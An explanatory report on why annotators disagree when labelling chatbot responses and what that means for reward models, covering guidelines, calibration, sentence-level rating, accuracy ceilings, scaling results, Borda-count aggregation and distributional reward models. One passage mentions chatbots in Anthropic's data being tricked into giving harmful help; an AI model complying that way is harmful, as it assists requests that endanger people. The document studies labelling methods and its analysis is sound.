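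Even a rule this simple leaves some cases unclear. Annotators would have to decide whether a factual question about how antidepressants work counts as a mental-health query, whether one reminder is enough for a conversation of 20 messages, and whether "I'm not a therapist" satisfies the rule. The developer can add answers to the rule, and each one takes another small choice away from annotators.

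### Definitions, context and examples

In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, workers who received a short definition disagreed about as often as those who gave their personal views, and there was no systematic difference in which posts each group disagreed about. The workers with the definition had probably kept using their own judgement. Instructions that define "helpful" as accurate, clear and complete may have just as little effect, because they leave annotators to decide what to do when a complete answer is less clear.

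Röttger and colleagues recommend that guidelines also include explanations and examples. But they tested their detailed guidelines as a whole, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed.

Examples are most useful when they deal with close cases, since annotators already agree on the easy ones. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* about OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. He complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", so a reader doesn't learn what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

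Giving annotators more context may reduce disagreement. Physicians disagreed about twice as often when a prompt lacked context, but nobody tested whether supplying it would help. A developer who doesn't know the real context can still ask all annotators to imagine the same reader, such as a curious adult with no scientific training. Two annotators would then be more likely to choose the same explanation of Schrödinger's cat. But if half the people who ask about it are physics students, the agreed label will be wrong for many of those students.

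### Calibration and discussion

In a calibration session, annotators rate practice items and discuss where their ratings differ. The three psychiatrists had one before they started and still agreed poorly.

Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, reported a similar result after more extensive preparation. Two education specialists scored chats in which a person worked on a task with AI teammates. They rated the person's conflict resolution and project management from 1 to 4, or recorded that there was too little evidence to judge. The researchers had already revised the rubric wherever earlier raters disagreed or found it ambiguous. After several rounds of calibration, the specialists' kappa was still only 0.45 to 0.64.

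Neither study measured agreement before the calibration session, so the session may have helped a good deal. Researchers could test this by having annotators rate a random half of the items before the session and the other half afterwards. Using different items would stop annotators from repeating what the group had decided.

The split of ratings into parts suggests that calibration has a limited effect if it only makes strict and lenient raters use the scale in the same way. In Leder and colleagues' study of artworks, removing leniency differences would raise the ICC for absolute agreement from 0.16 to about 0.18. In HealthBench, where leniency was a tiny part of the variance, the gain would be about one percentage point. A-or-B labels would not change, because leniency doesn't affect them. To make people agree more about preferences, a calibration session has to change how they weigh one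 quality against another.

Discussing the items themselves usually has a larger effect, but the resulting agreement is harder to interpret. Agreement among OpenAI's researchers rose to about 95 percent on the summaries they had discussed. If two of three annotators prefer response A and the third switches to A after a discussion, pairwise agreement on that item rises from 33 to 100 percent, whether the third annotator learned that response B contained a factual error or just got tired of arguing.

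Discussion should resolve a dispute when one person has missed something that the other can point to, such as a wrong date or an ignored instruction. In a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators withdrew some of their own labels after reading explanations, but much of the disagreement remained. If two people have understood both responses and one wants more detail, talking can clarify why they disagree without giving either of them a reason to change. To test whether people who changed their judgement were persuaded or gave in to social pressure, a researcher could ask each person to judge the pair again in private a few weeks later, along with new pairs that raise the same issue.

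### Rating sentence by sentence

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with several narrower ones. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested how narrow those judgements should be. They used 100 real questions from patients, each answered by a doctor and by the language models GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the answers, three per question.

The physicians rated every answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. They rated the answer as a whole and also rated up to six of its sentences one at a time, with the rest of the answer still visible. The comparison is more direct than most because the same people rated the same answers in both formats. Both formats used the same three criteria, so the study doesn't compare a rubric with an overall preference.

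Bologna and colleagues measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, and calculated it in two ways for the sentence ratings.

| Criterion | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

Splitting up the answer raised agreement on correctness but more than halved the kappa for relevance. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check a medical claim on its own, whereas relevance depends on how several parts of the answer fit together. A sentence about how a drug works might look like a digression by itself but be useful preparation for the advice that follows. Judging how well the answer communicated risks was difficult in either format, probably because the physicians had to think of warnings that it should have included but didn't.

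The gain on correctness may be less impressive than it looks, because the high agreement may mostly mean that the physicians found very few errors. Randolph's kappa calculates chance agreement from the number of options alone, so with two options it is always 50 percent, even if raters choose one of them almost every time. In the sentence format, the average correctness scores for the three sources were 0.93, 0.98 and 0.99. If those scores are roughly the share of answers that passed, physicians who passed answers at random at the same rates would still agree 94 percent of the time and reach a Randolph's kappa of 0.87.

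The format also changed which answers scored highest. When physicians rated whole answers, those written by doctors scored 0.78 for correctness, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When they rated individual sentences, the doctors' answers scored 0.99, the highest of the three.

Bologna and colleagues' explanation is that the models' answers seemed more correct because they were longer and more elaborate, until the physicians had to check them line by line. If they are right, the sentence ratings are more accurate as well as more consistent. But an answer can contain only true sentences and still leave out something the patient needed to know. A physician rating the whole answer might reasonably mark it down for that, but has nowhere to record the problem when rating single sentences.

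Sentence ratings also took nearly twice as long as whole-answer ratings, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Rating three sentences per answer instead of six would take about as long as rating the whole answer, and Bologna and colleagues found that the results correlated strongly with ratings of all six. They recommend sentence ratings for correctness and whole-answer ratings for relevance.

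### What experts can put into words

Developers often base guidelines on what experts say they look for. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that these accounts leave out a lot. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They later filled in a questionnaire about their professional background, the criteria they used for each quality and their reasoning on a few sample proposals.

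The researchers then tried to make a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict each expert's scores. They used model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's parameters. One version used only the expert's background, another added the stated criteria, and a third also added the reasoning on the samples.

Adding the criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts, better for one and no different for the other. The average share of scores that the model predicted exactly fell from 29 to 26 percent, and to 24 percent when the researchers also added the reasoning. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they use but can't easily express as rules.

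There are several other possible explanations. The model was small by current standards, and may have handled the extra text badly even if the criteria were accurate. The experts wrote their criteria after they had done the scoring, so they may have described a tidier method than the one they had used. Their standards may also have moved. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5 percent of the scores were unchanged, although none moved by more than a point. (That figure is uncertain too, since the published percentages could come from as few as eight scores.)

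Some of the drops were also tiny. One expert's result fell from 23.3 to 20.9 percent, equivalent to one prediction out of 43. If the criteria had no effect, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7 percent of the time. The study therefore gives reason to doubt that written criteria capture expert judgement, but it is weaker evidence that they do harm.

Scored examples helped the model more than descriptions did. One example raised average accuracy from 16 to 22 percent and six raised it to 25 percent, but adding more brought no consistent improvement. The average gain from a single example ranged from 2.5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the example. Human annotators may learn differently, but a developer could easily test this by giving one group an expert's criteria and another group a few of the expert's scored examples, then checking which group better predicts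 the expert's other scores.

### How much written principles leave open

Developers also write principles for models, such as "be helpful" or "avoid harm", and have another AI system judge which response follows them better. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often such principles settle a comparison. They took the 21 seed principles of Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that consulted the public on how a chatbot should behave. The organisers had written these principles to start the consultation. Buyl and colleagues then had GPT-4o decide, for each principle separately, which of two responses followed it better or whether there was no clear difference. Each pair of responses then fell into one of three groups:

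- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one response and some favour the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

Principles conflicted on 15 to 20 percent of pairs in two safety datasets, Anthropic's 2022 data and PKU-SafeRLHF. In those cases, the annotator decided which principle took priority. None of the 21 principles took priority in every conflict in the Anthropic data, so even a strict ranking of them would not have reproduced the annotators' choices.

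People also labelled against the principles when the principles agreed, in 28.9 percent of such cases in the Anthropic data and 14.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF. If these departures were independent and equally likely on every pair, two annotators would disagree on 41 percent of these comparisons in the Anthropic data and 25 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Buyl and colleagues call these labels arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The Anthropic crowdworkers had never seen the 21 principles and may have cared about something missing from the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged which response followed a principle better. When GPT-4o acted as an annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1 percent of the time, but that consensus was based on its own earlier judgements.

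Adding principles to the guidelines doesn't remove the need for judgement. Suppose two replies to a question about a headache are "take an aspirin" and "see a doctor". A principle about being helpful favours the first, and one about referring people to experts favours the second. Deleting the principle about experts ends the conflict, but the remaining principle may favour neither of two equally helpful replies, even if only one mentions a doctor. Buyl and colleagues explain that lengthening the list tends to replace indifference with conflict, while shortening it or making it more specific does the reverse.

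Knowing which principle an annotator had in mind would at least help. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record the guideline they relied on for each item. If two people choose different responses and cite different guidelines, the developer has to decide which guideline takes priority. If they cite the same guideline, its wording is probably unclear. These records may not show annotators' real reasons, since people in Wu's experiment fluently defended choices they had never made.

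OpenAI has recently moved away from detailed rules, at least for style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), it reorganised its description of model behaviour around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. It wants models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance, and that style should now adapt to what people prefer. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) adds that most of the remaining rules are defaults, which users and developers can change.

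The Model Spec describes how models should behave, but the change also bears on how annotators should label responses. Length and format were among the most common causes of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' samples. With a fixed house style, annotators could agree about them by applying a rule. If style should depend on the user, annotators who don't know the user have no rule to apply and may disagree because they guess differently.

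The line between style and values is also disputable. Mowshowitz objects that the retired material included passages about loving humanity and being curious, which he considers far more than stylistic preferences. He also notes that the five values often conflict, so the Model Spec still leaves trade-offs to judgement.

### Reliable labels that measure the wrong thing

Labels are reliable if another set of annotators would give nearly the same ones, and valid if they measure what the developer cares about. Labels can easily be reliable without being valid. Annotators who count characters correctly will agree on which of two responses is longer, but length is weak evidence of which is better. The near-total agreement on MKA's pass/fail criteria is useful only to the extent that those criteria cover what makes a report or spreadsheet good.

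A standard formula shows how reliability and validity combine:

correlation of a rating with the outcome = correlation without rating noise × √reliability.

Suppose a developer wants ratings that predict whether a reply will help someone in distress. Annotators can check whether the reply contains an AI reminder with a reliability of 0.99, but suppose the reminder has a correlation of only 0.2 with being helped. Suppose also that overall clinical judgement would have a correlation of 0.7 with being helped if there were no noise, but has a reliability of 0.27, about what the psychiatrists achieved. The correlation with the outcome is then 0.20 for the reminder check, 0.36 for one psychiatrist's judgement and 0.51 for the average of three psychiatrists. In this invented example, the psychiatrists' ratings predict the outcome much better than the reminder check, even though the psychiatrists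 disagree far more often.

With other numbers, the simple check would do better. To find out which is better in practice, a developer needs evidence from outside the labels, such as what users did after reading the reply or whether they still thought it was good advice a week later. Agreement rates are much cheaper to collect, so it is tempting to keep whatever criteria people agree on.

In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians agreed least about whether an answer communicated risks. Dropping that criterion from the whole-answer ratings would raise the average kappa from 0.56 to 0.73. But the two models and the doctors all scored worst on that criterion, with none above 0.4 in either format, so the more reliable rubric would no longer detect the most serious weakness in the answers.

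## Whether bigger reward models help

A bigger reward model cannot reduce disagreement among annotators, because it learns from labels they have already given. It may still predict their choices better, but how much better depends on how evenly they are split. If half prefer each response, even a perfect model would predict an individual annotator's choice correctly only about half the time.

### The accuracy ceiling

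Suppose a share p of people prefer response A, and a reward model has to predict the choice of someone about whom it has no information. A prediction of A is right with probability p, and a prediction of B with probability 1 − p. The best possible accuracy is therefore

max(p, 1 − p).

This gives the 70 percent limit described in the first section for a 70–30 split. A dataset's accuracy ceiling is the average of this limit over all its comparisons.

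The pairwise agreement rate only narrows the ceiling to a range. Suppose two annotators agree 63 percent of the time. At one extreme, everyone agrees on 26 percent of the comparisons and splits evenly on the rest. Agreement is then 0.26 × 1 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63. The best predictor gets all the clear comparisons right and half of the others, so the ceiling is also 63 percent.

At the other extreme, annotators split 75.5 to 24.5 on every comparison, which produces 63 percent agreement. A model that always picks the majority's choice is then right 75.5 percent of the time.

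| Pairwise agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63% | 75.5% |
| 67% | 67% | 79% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |

The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is never lower than the annotators' agreement rate, so a model can match annotators more often than they match one another. It can do this without having better judgement, because it can predict the majority preference every time, while annotators follow their own tastes and are sometimes in the minority. If a model reaches 72 percent accuracy on labels with 63 percent agreement, the annotators still disagree as often as before.

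Researchers need several labels for each comparison to find out where in the range a dataset falls, but many of the datasets they use to test reward models have only one.

### Accuracy as reward models grow

The widest test of reward model size is *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on about 15 million pairs of answers from the website Stack Exchange. In each pair, the answer with more net votes counted as the better one.

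Reward models of every size improved steadily with more training data on test pairs where one response contained a planted flaw. On mathematics, coding and factual questions, the largest model improved throughout, the middle one improved on some tests and the smallest on none. On subjective preferences, no model improved with more data, and the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter one.

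The flat result doesn't show that the models had hit the ceiling. The subjective tests used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous chatbots, and labels from HelpSteer2's annotators and GPT-4. Stack Exchange voters may have different preferences, so learning those more precisely won't necessarily make a model better at predicting the test labels.

Style explains part of the result. Early in training, a model picked the voters' favourite answer 82 percent of the time when that answer was the longer one, but only 57 percent when it was the shorter one. Further training improved accuracy on the shorter favourites without reducing it on the longer ones, and larger models relied less on length and formatting. Some of the test labels still rewarded length, which lowered the larger models' scores. Adjusting for style put the 72-billion-parameter model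 ahead of the 7-billion one on the human labels, but more training data still brought no improvement.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on about 800,000 ordinary preference pairs. The table shows their accuracy after the adjustment for style.

| Test | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Users' choices in Chatbot Arena | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness | 79.3% | 80.9% |
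| Polished responses that are wrong or off-topic | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Coding problems | 67.8% | 73.5% |
| Difficult science questions | 57.6% | 63.8% |
| General knowledge questions | 70.3% | 79.3% |

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold raised accuracy by about two points on users' choices and nine on general knowledge. Nobody can calculate the accuracy ceiling for users' choices, because each comparison has only one user's vote. If two users would agree 63 percent of the time, 68.9 percent could already be the ceiling.

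In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) looked at 10,794 comparisons from the same website, all involving creative or practical requests that didn't depend on technical accuracy. Two annotators reviewed 50 of these comparisons and found both responses acceptable in more than 92 percent of them.

Seven existing reward models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, predicted the users' choices only 60 to 69 percent of the time. Their scores on a benchmark that mainly tests correctness ranged more widely, from 59 to 84 percent. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the users' own choices hardly helped. Its accuracy rose from 59.5 to 64.6 percent on new topics, but fell from 65.1 to 62.3 percent on comparisons that depended on new criteria.

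The best of seven small models scored about 70 percent, so the ceiling is at least about that high. Jia and colleagues describe 70 percent as a ceiling and link it to how often people agree, but a larger model might do better. Without repeated votes on each comparison, we can't tell how much better.

### A score of 81.8 percent on creative writing

One published result seems hard to reconcile with any ceiling near 70 percent. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The researchers removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors so that the texts in each pair would differ only in writing quality. Four standard reward models, which output a single number, averaged 52.7 percent, barely better than guessing. A model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses scored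 81.8 percent.

That was the best score of one 7-billion-parameter model, and it was in English. The model scored 73.3 percent in Chinese, and the other two reasoning models scored between 50 and 63 percent. The average across all three models and both languages was about 65 percent.

Size can't explain the best result, because the model that did best beat one with 14 billion parameters. Reasoning alone can't explain it either. When the researchers asked 14 general-purpose language models to pick the better text, those that reasoned at length did no better than the rest. OpenAI's o3, one of the models that reasoned at length, scored 48.1 percent in English.

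Ying and colleagues also report that a standard reward model with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion. The Chinese scores, 51.2 and 52.0 percent, support this. The English scores are less reliable. In seven of the eight genres, the scores published for the 27-billion-parameter model are identical to those of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which looks like a copying error.

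The 81.8 percent is compatible with the ceiling because of how the researchers chose the pairs. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every request, and three annotators scored the responses from 0 to 3. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two annotators favoured the same response and the scores were at least a point apart. The annotators had also spent eight hours learning a single rubric and discussing practice texts.

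Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A in every pair, and a model always predicts A. Its accuracy depends on the labels used to score it.

| Label the model has to match | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random person's choice | 70% |
| The majority choice of three people | 78% |
| The choice of three people, keeping only pairs on which they all agree | 93% |

The last figure is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³). The benchmark's rule is stricter than a simple majority but doesn't require everyone to agree. It also requires a gap in the scores, which removes many of the pairs on which people would split evenly. A model could therefore score above 80 percent on this benchmark and still correctly predict an individual reader's choice on ordinary pairs much less often.

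### Bigger judges and a single standard

Larger reward models help more when there is one consistent standard to learn. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained a 32-billion-parameter model on votes for short stories on Reddit. It agreed with the votes on 79 percent of new pairs. They then trained smaller models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. The smaller models compared new stories written by a language model, which was trained on their choices. The 32-billion-parameter model rated the results.

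Larger judges generally produced better-rated writers, even when the judge was already bigger than the writer. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, each doubling in judge size was associated with a writer rating about 136 Elo points higher. On the usual Elo scale, a writer with that advantage would win about 69 percent of comparisons.

All the judges learned from one model's verdicts, and the same model marked the results. No person rated these stories, so annotator disagreement could not limit the gains. The study is evidence that bigger models imitate a standard better, but it doesn't show whether they would better satisfy readers on both sides of a disagreement.

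Accuracy was also an unreliable guide to usefulness. Judges that reasoned first matched the 32-billion-parameter model more often, yet they trained lower-rated writers in seven of eight setups. One judge with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better writer than its later version did with 82.3 percent. Highly rated writing could also be very uniform. In one setup, 94 percent of stories from the best-rated stage of training had the same opening line.

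### Strong preferences on split pairs

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher, but the size of the gap between the scores matters too. The model should give two responses similar scores when people are divided over them, so that training doesn't push the language model hard towards one side.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this. One of their models learned to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average gap between its scores for the two responses.

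| Annotators' judgements | Average score gap |
|---|---|
| They agreed on the better response | 1.57 |
| Most of them called it a tie | 0.86 |
| Their preferences diverged | 1.22 |
| They had significant preferences for opposite responses | 1.34 |

The gap was narrowest for ties, as it should be. But when annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, it was 85 percent as wide as when they agreed.

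Larger reward models were no better at giving disputed pairs narrower gaps. The study measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a random disputed pair has a narrower gap than a random undisputed one, so guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, a 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.494 and a 70-billion-parameter one scored 0.400. Scores below 0.5 mean that disputed pairs tended to have wider gaps than undisputed ones. The larger model clearly didn't solve the problem, but this isn't a clean test of size because these two models had different training data from the smaller ones in the study.

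Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model on every annotator's label made it less confident overall. The average probability it gave to the response it scored higher fell from 79 to 67 percent on agreed pairs and from 66 to 58 percent on ties. Its AUROC was still only 0.438. In theory, this training should help, because the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the gap between the two responses' scores reflects how annotators split.

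To give smaller score gaps to pairs that will divide people, a reward model has to identify those pairs from their text. The two responses in a disputed pair often differ in obvious ways, such as one being several times longer. A model that has learned that readers usually like detail will probably give such a pair a large score gap, even though length is what the readers disagree about.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) found a related weakness in an older, much smaller reward model. They asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when a prompt had one correct answer, but only at 0.57 when several answers could be correct.

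### How pooled labels choose a winner

When annotators want different things, a reward model still has to put the responses in one order. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that standard training ranks responses by their **Borda count**, the probability that a response beats another, averaged over all the others. The name comes from a voting rule that awards points for every place on a ballot.

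Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about anxiety with no reminder that it is an AI, with a one-line reminder, or with a long warning. Sixty percent of annotators prefer no reminder, then the short reminder, then the warning. The other 40 percent prefer the short reminder, then the warning, then no reminder.

| Reply | Beats no reminder | Beats short reminder | Beats long warning | Borda count |
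|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Short reminder | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long warning | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers no reminder to each of the two alternatives, but the short reminder has the highest Borda count and gets the highest score. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 0 for no reminder, 0.31 for the short one and −1.24 for the warning. The model predicts that 58 percent of people prefer the short reminder to none, but only 40 percent do.

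A bigger model would not fix this. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score, so extra capacity brings a reward model closer to the Borda ranking.

The short reminder is arguably a good choice, since nobody ranks it last. But if the long warning had never appeared in the data, the reply with no reminder would have won, so the method's ranking of two replies depends on which other replies annotators happened to see. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60 percent falsely claimed to prefer the long warning to the short reminder, the short reminder's count would fall to 40 percent and the reply with no reminder would win.

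The labels also don't show how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most users prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on the users' labels makes the chatbot slightly better for that majority and much worse for the students who need the grant.

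*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the comparison with elections is limited. Voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous range of related responses, and the responses annotators see change as the model trains. Real training only approximates the ideal case that the theorem describes.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

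A distributional reward model predicts how much people's judgements of a response vary, as well as the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested one on Anthropic's 2022 data, which combine labels from two tasks. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one task and the response that avoided helping with harmful requests in the other. The model detected the conflict between the two tasks without information about which task each label came from. When the researchers ranked responses by the low end of the predicted range, the model favoured far fewer of the responses in which a chatbot had been tricked into giving harmful help.

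In one common version, each response has an average score μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that someone prefers A is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. A split vote can now mean that the two averages are close or that opinions of the responses vary widely.

Zhang and colleagues improved on this by also using ties and the strength of each preference. A predicted difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. They also trained a model to predict how many annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. All the models in the table have 8 billion parameters.

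| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Average and spread, from choices alone | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Average and spread, with ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Share of annotators giving each rating | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

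The paper reports a gain of 0.16 in AUROC for identifying disputed pairs in MultiPref, from 0.458 to 0.615. The starting score was worse than chance, so the final score is only 0.115 above chance. Disputed pairs remain difficult to identify from their text, as they were with the physicians' labels in HealthBench. Accuracy barely changed, as one would expect, because knowing how much annotators disagree doesn't help predict which side a particular annotator will take.

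Even a weak detector of disagreement can help find extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues used their model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the AI judge favoured the complying response every time.

The averages and spreads are also hard to interpret. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that A-or-B choices alone can't determine them. If every average and standard deviation doubles, the predicted choices stay the same. The paper solves this by also using labels for whether a response clears a low bar and a high bar.

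We can work out the average and standard deviation of a response's scores from the percentages of people who think it clears the low bar and the high bar. Suppose the low bar is at 0 and the high bar at 1. If 84 percent think the response clears the low bar and 50 percent think it clears the high one, the average and standard deviation are both 1. If only 69 percent think it clears the low bar and 50 percent still think it clears the high one, the average stays at 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

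This method raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3 from 79.4 percent to between 80 and 84 percent on a general benchmark, depending on the source of the extra labels. Accuracy at predicting people's choices in Chatbot Arena rose from 60.9 percent to between 61.4 and 63.0 percent.

The extra labels came from other AI models, though, and the comparison models did not have them. Some of the gain may therefore come from copying a stronger model's judgement. The labels are also weak evidence of how much people differ, because each came from a single AI score rather than a group of annotators. Asking several people whether each response meets the two thresholds would test the idea better.

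Developers can also train an AI judge to state what share of people would prefer each response. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes a reward that penalises the judge by the squared difference between the stated share and the label, which makes honest estimates the best strategy. If 70 percent of people prefer A, a judge that always states 70 percent has an average penalty of 0.21, while one that always states 100 percent has a penalty of 0.30. In theory, this works even with one label per comparison, if the judge has enough comparisons to learn from.

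Simpler changes help as well. Afsharrad and colleagues found that reward models trained on the strength of each preference were less confident on subtle comparisons and made fewer confident mistakes. Padmakumar and colleagues used ten AI judgements per pair to estimate how divided people would be, then trained their reward model to leave a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the judgements agreed. On prompts with several valid answers, the model's correlation with the annotators' estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63.

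### Predicting one person's choice

Information about the annotator can raise the maximum accuracy a reward model can reach. If 70 percent of people always choose A and 30 percent always choose B, a model that can identify each person's group could be right every time. If each person instead chooses A 70 percent of the time, knowing who is judging doesn't improve the model's accuracy.

For a model with full information about a person, the limit on prediction accuracy depends on how often that person repeats their choices. In the small study of chatbots with memory, participants repeated 68 percent of their choices after three days. Ignoring ties, the same arithmetic as before gives a ceiling between 68 and 80 percent for predicting those participants' choices.

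Jia and colleagues trained reward models that take a person's criteria into account, such as a preference for concise replies. Their 4-billion-parameter model picked the response that fitted the criteria about 95 percent of the time on average, including in tests where the researchers had dropped, added or replaced some criteria. An 8-billion-parameter version did no better.

These scores measure how well the reward model can work out which response a set of criteria favours, not how well it predicts real users' choices. GPT-4o wrote the criteria after reading both responses, producing one set to justify choosing A and another to justify choosing B. Real users would have to state their criteria in advance, and the business experts in an earlier study wrote criteria that did little to help a model predict their scores. A better test would collect each user's criteria first and then check them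 against that user's later choices.

The study does show how much a ranking can depend on the criteria. Among 12 language models, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first for detailed analysis and last for concise, readable answers. The reverse was true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An average of the two rankings would be a poor guide for anyone who strongly prefers detail or concision.

### Acting on a predicted split

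A model that represents disagreement may also preserve mistakes. Suppose one response contains a factual error that would lead anyone who noticed it to reject the response, but 10 percent of annotators miss the error and choose that response. A distributional model may learn that one person in ten prefers the wrong answer. If a developer then penalised divisive responses, the correct answer would score lower.

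The right way to handle disagreement depends on why annotators disagree. Saravanan and colleagues distinguish three options: average out the noise, personalise the response, or ask for more information. In their simulations, a rule that used only ordinary A-or-B labels did little better than chance at choosing among these options, because such labels can't show why annotators disagree. A larger reward model trained on the same labels would have the same problem.

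Even if a developer knows that a split reflects firm preferences, they still have to choose how a shared chatbot responds. Suppose response A has an average score of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, while B has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A developer who maximises the average will choose A. One who ranks responses by the score that 90 percent of people's ratings would exceed will choose B, because that score is about 1.4 for A and about 2.4 for B.

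Fang and colleagues found that this sort of caution led to responses that another reward model rated more highly. The rule is sensible when people dislike a response because they think it is dangerous. But if it were applied to comic poems, it might replace a poem that many readers love with one that nobody minds.

Personalisation avoids this trade-off for matters such as response length, where one user's choice needn't affect anyone else. It doesn't settle whether a chatbot should help with a request that could harm other people, however strongly the user wants it to. New users also need a default answer, because their preferences are still unknown.
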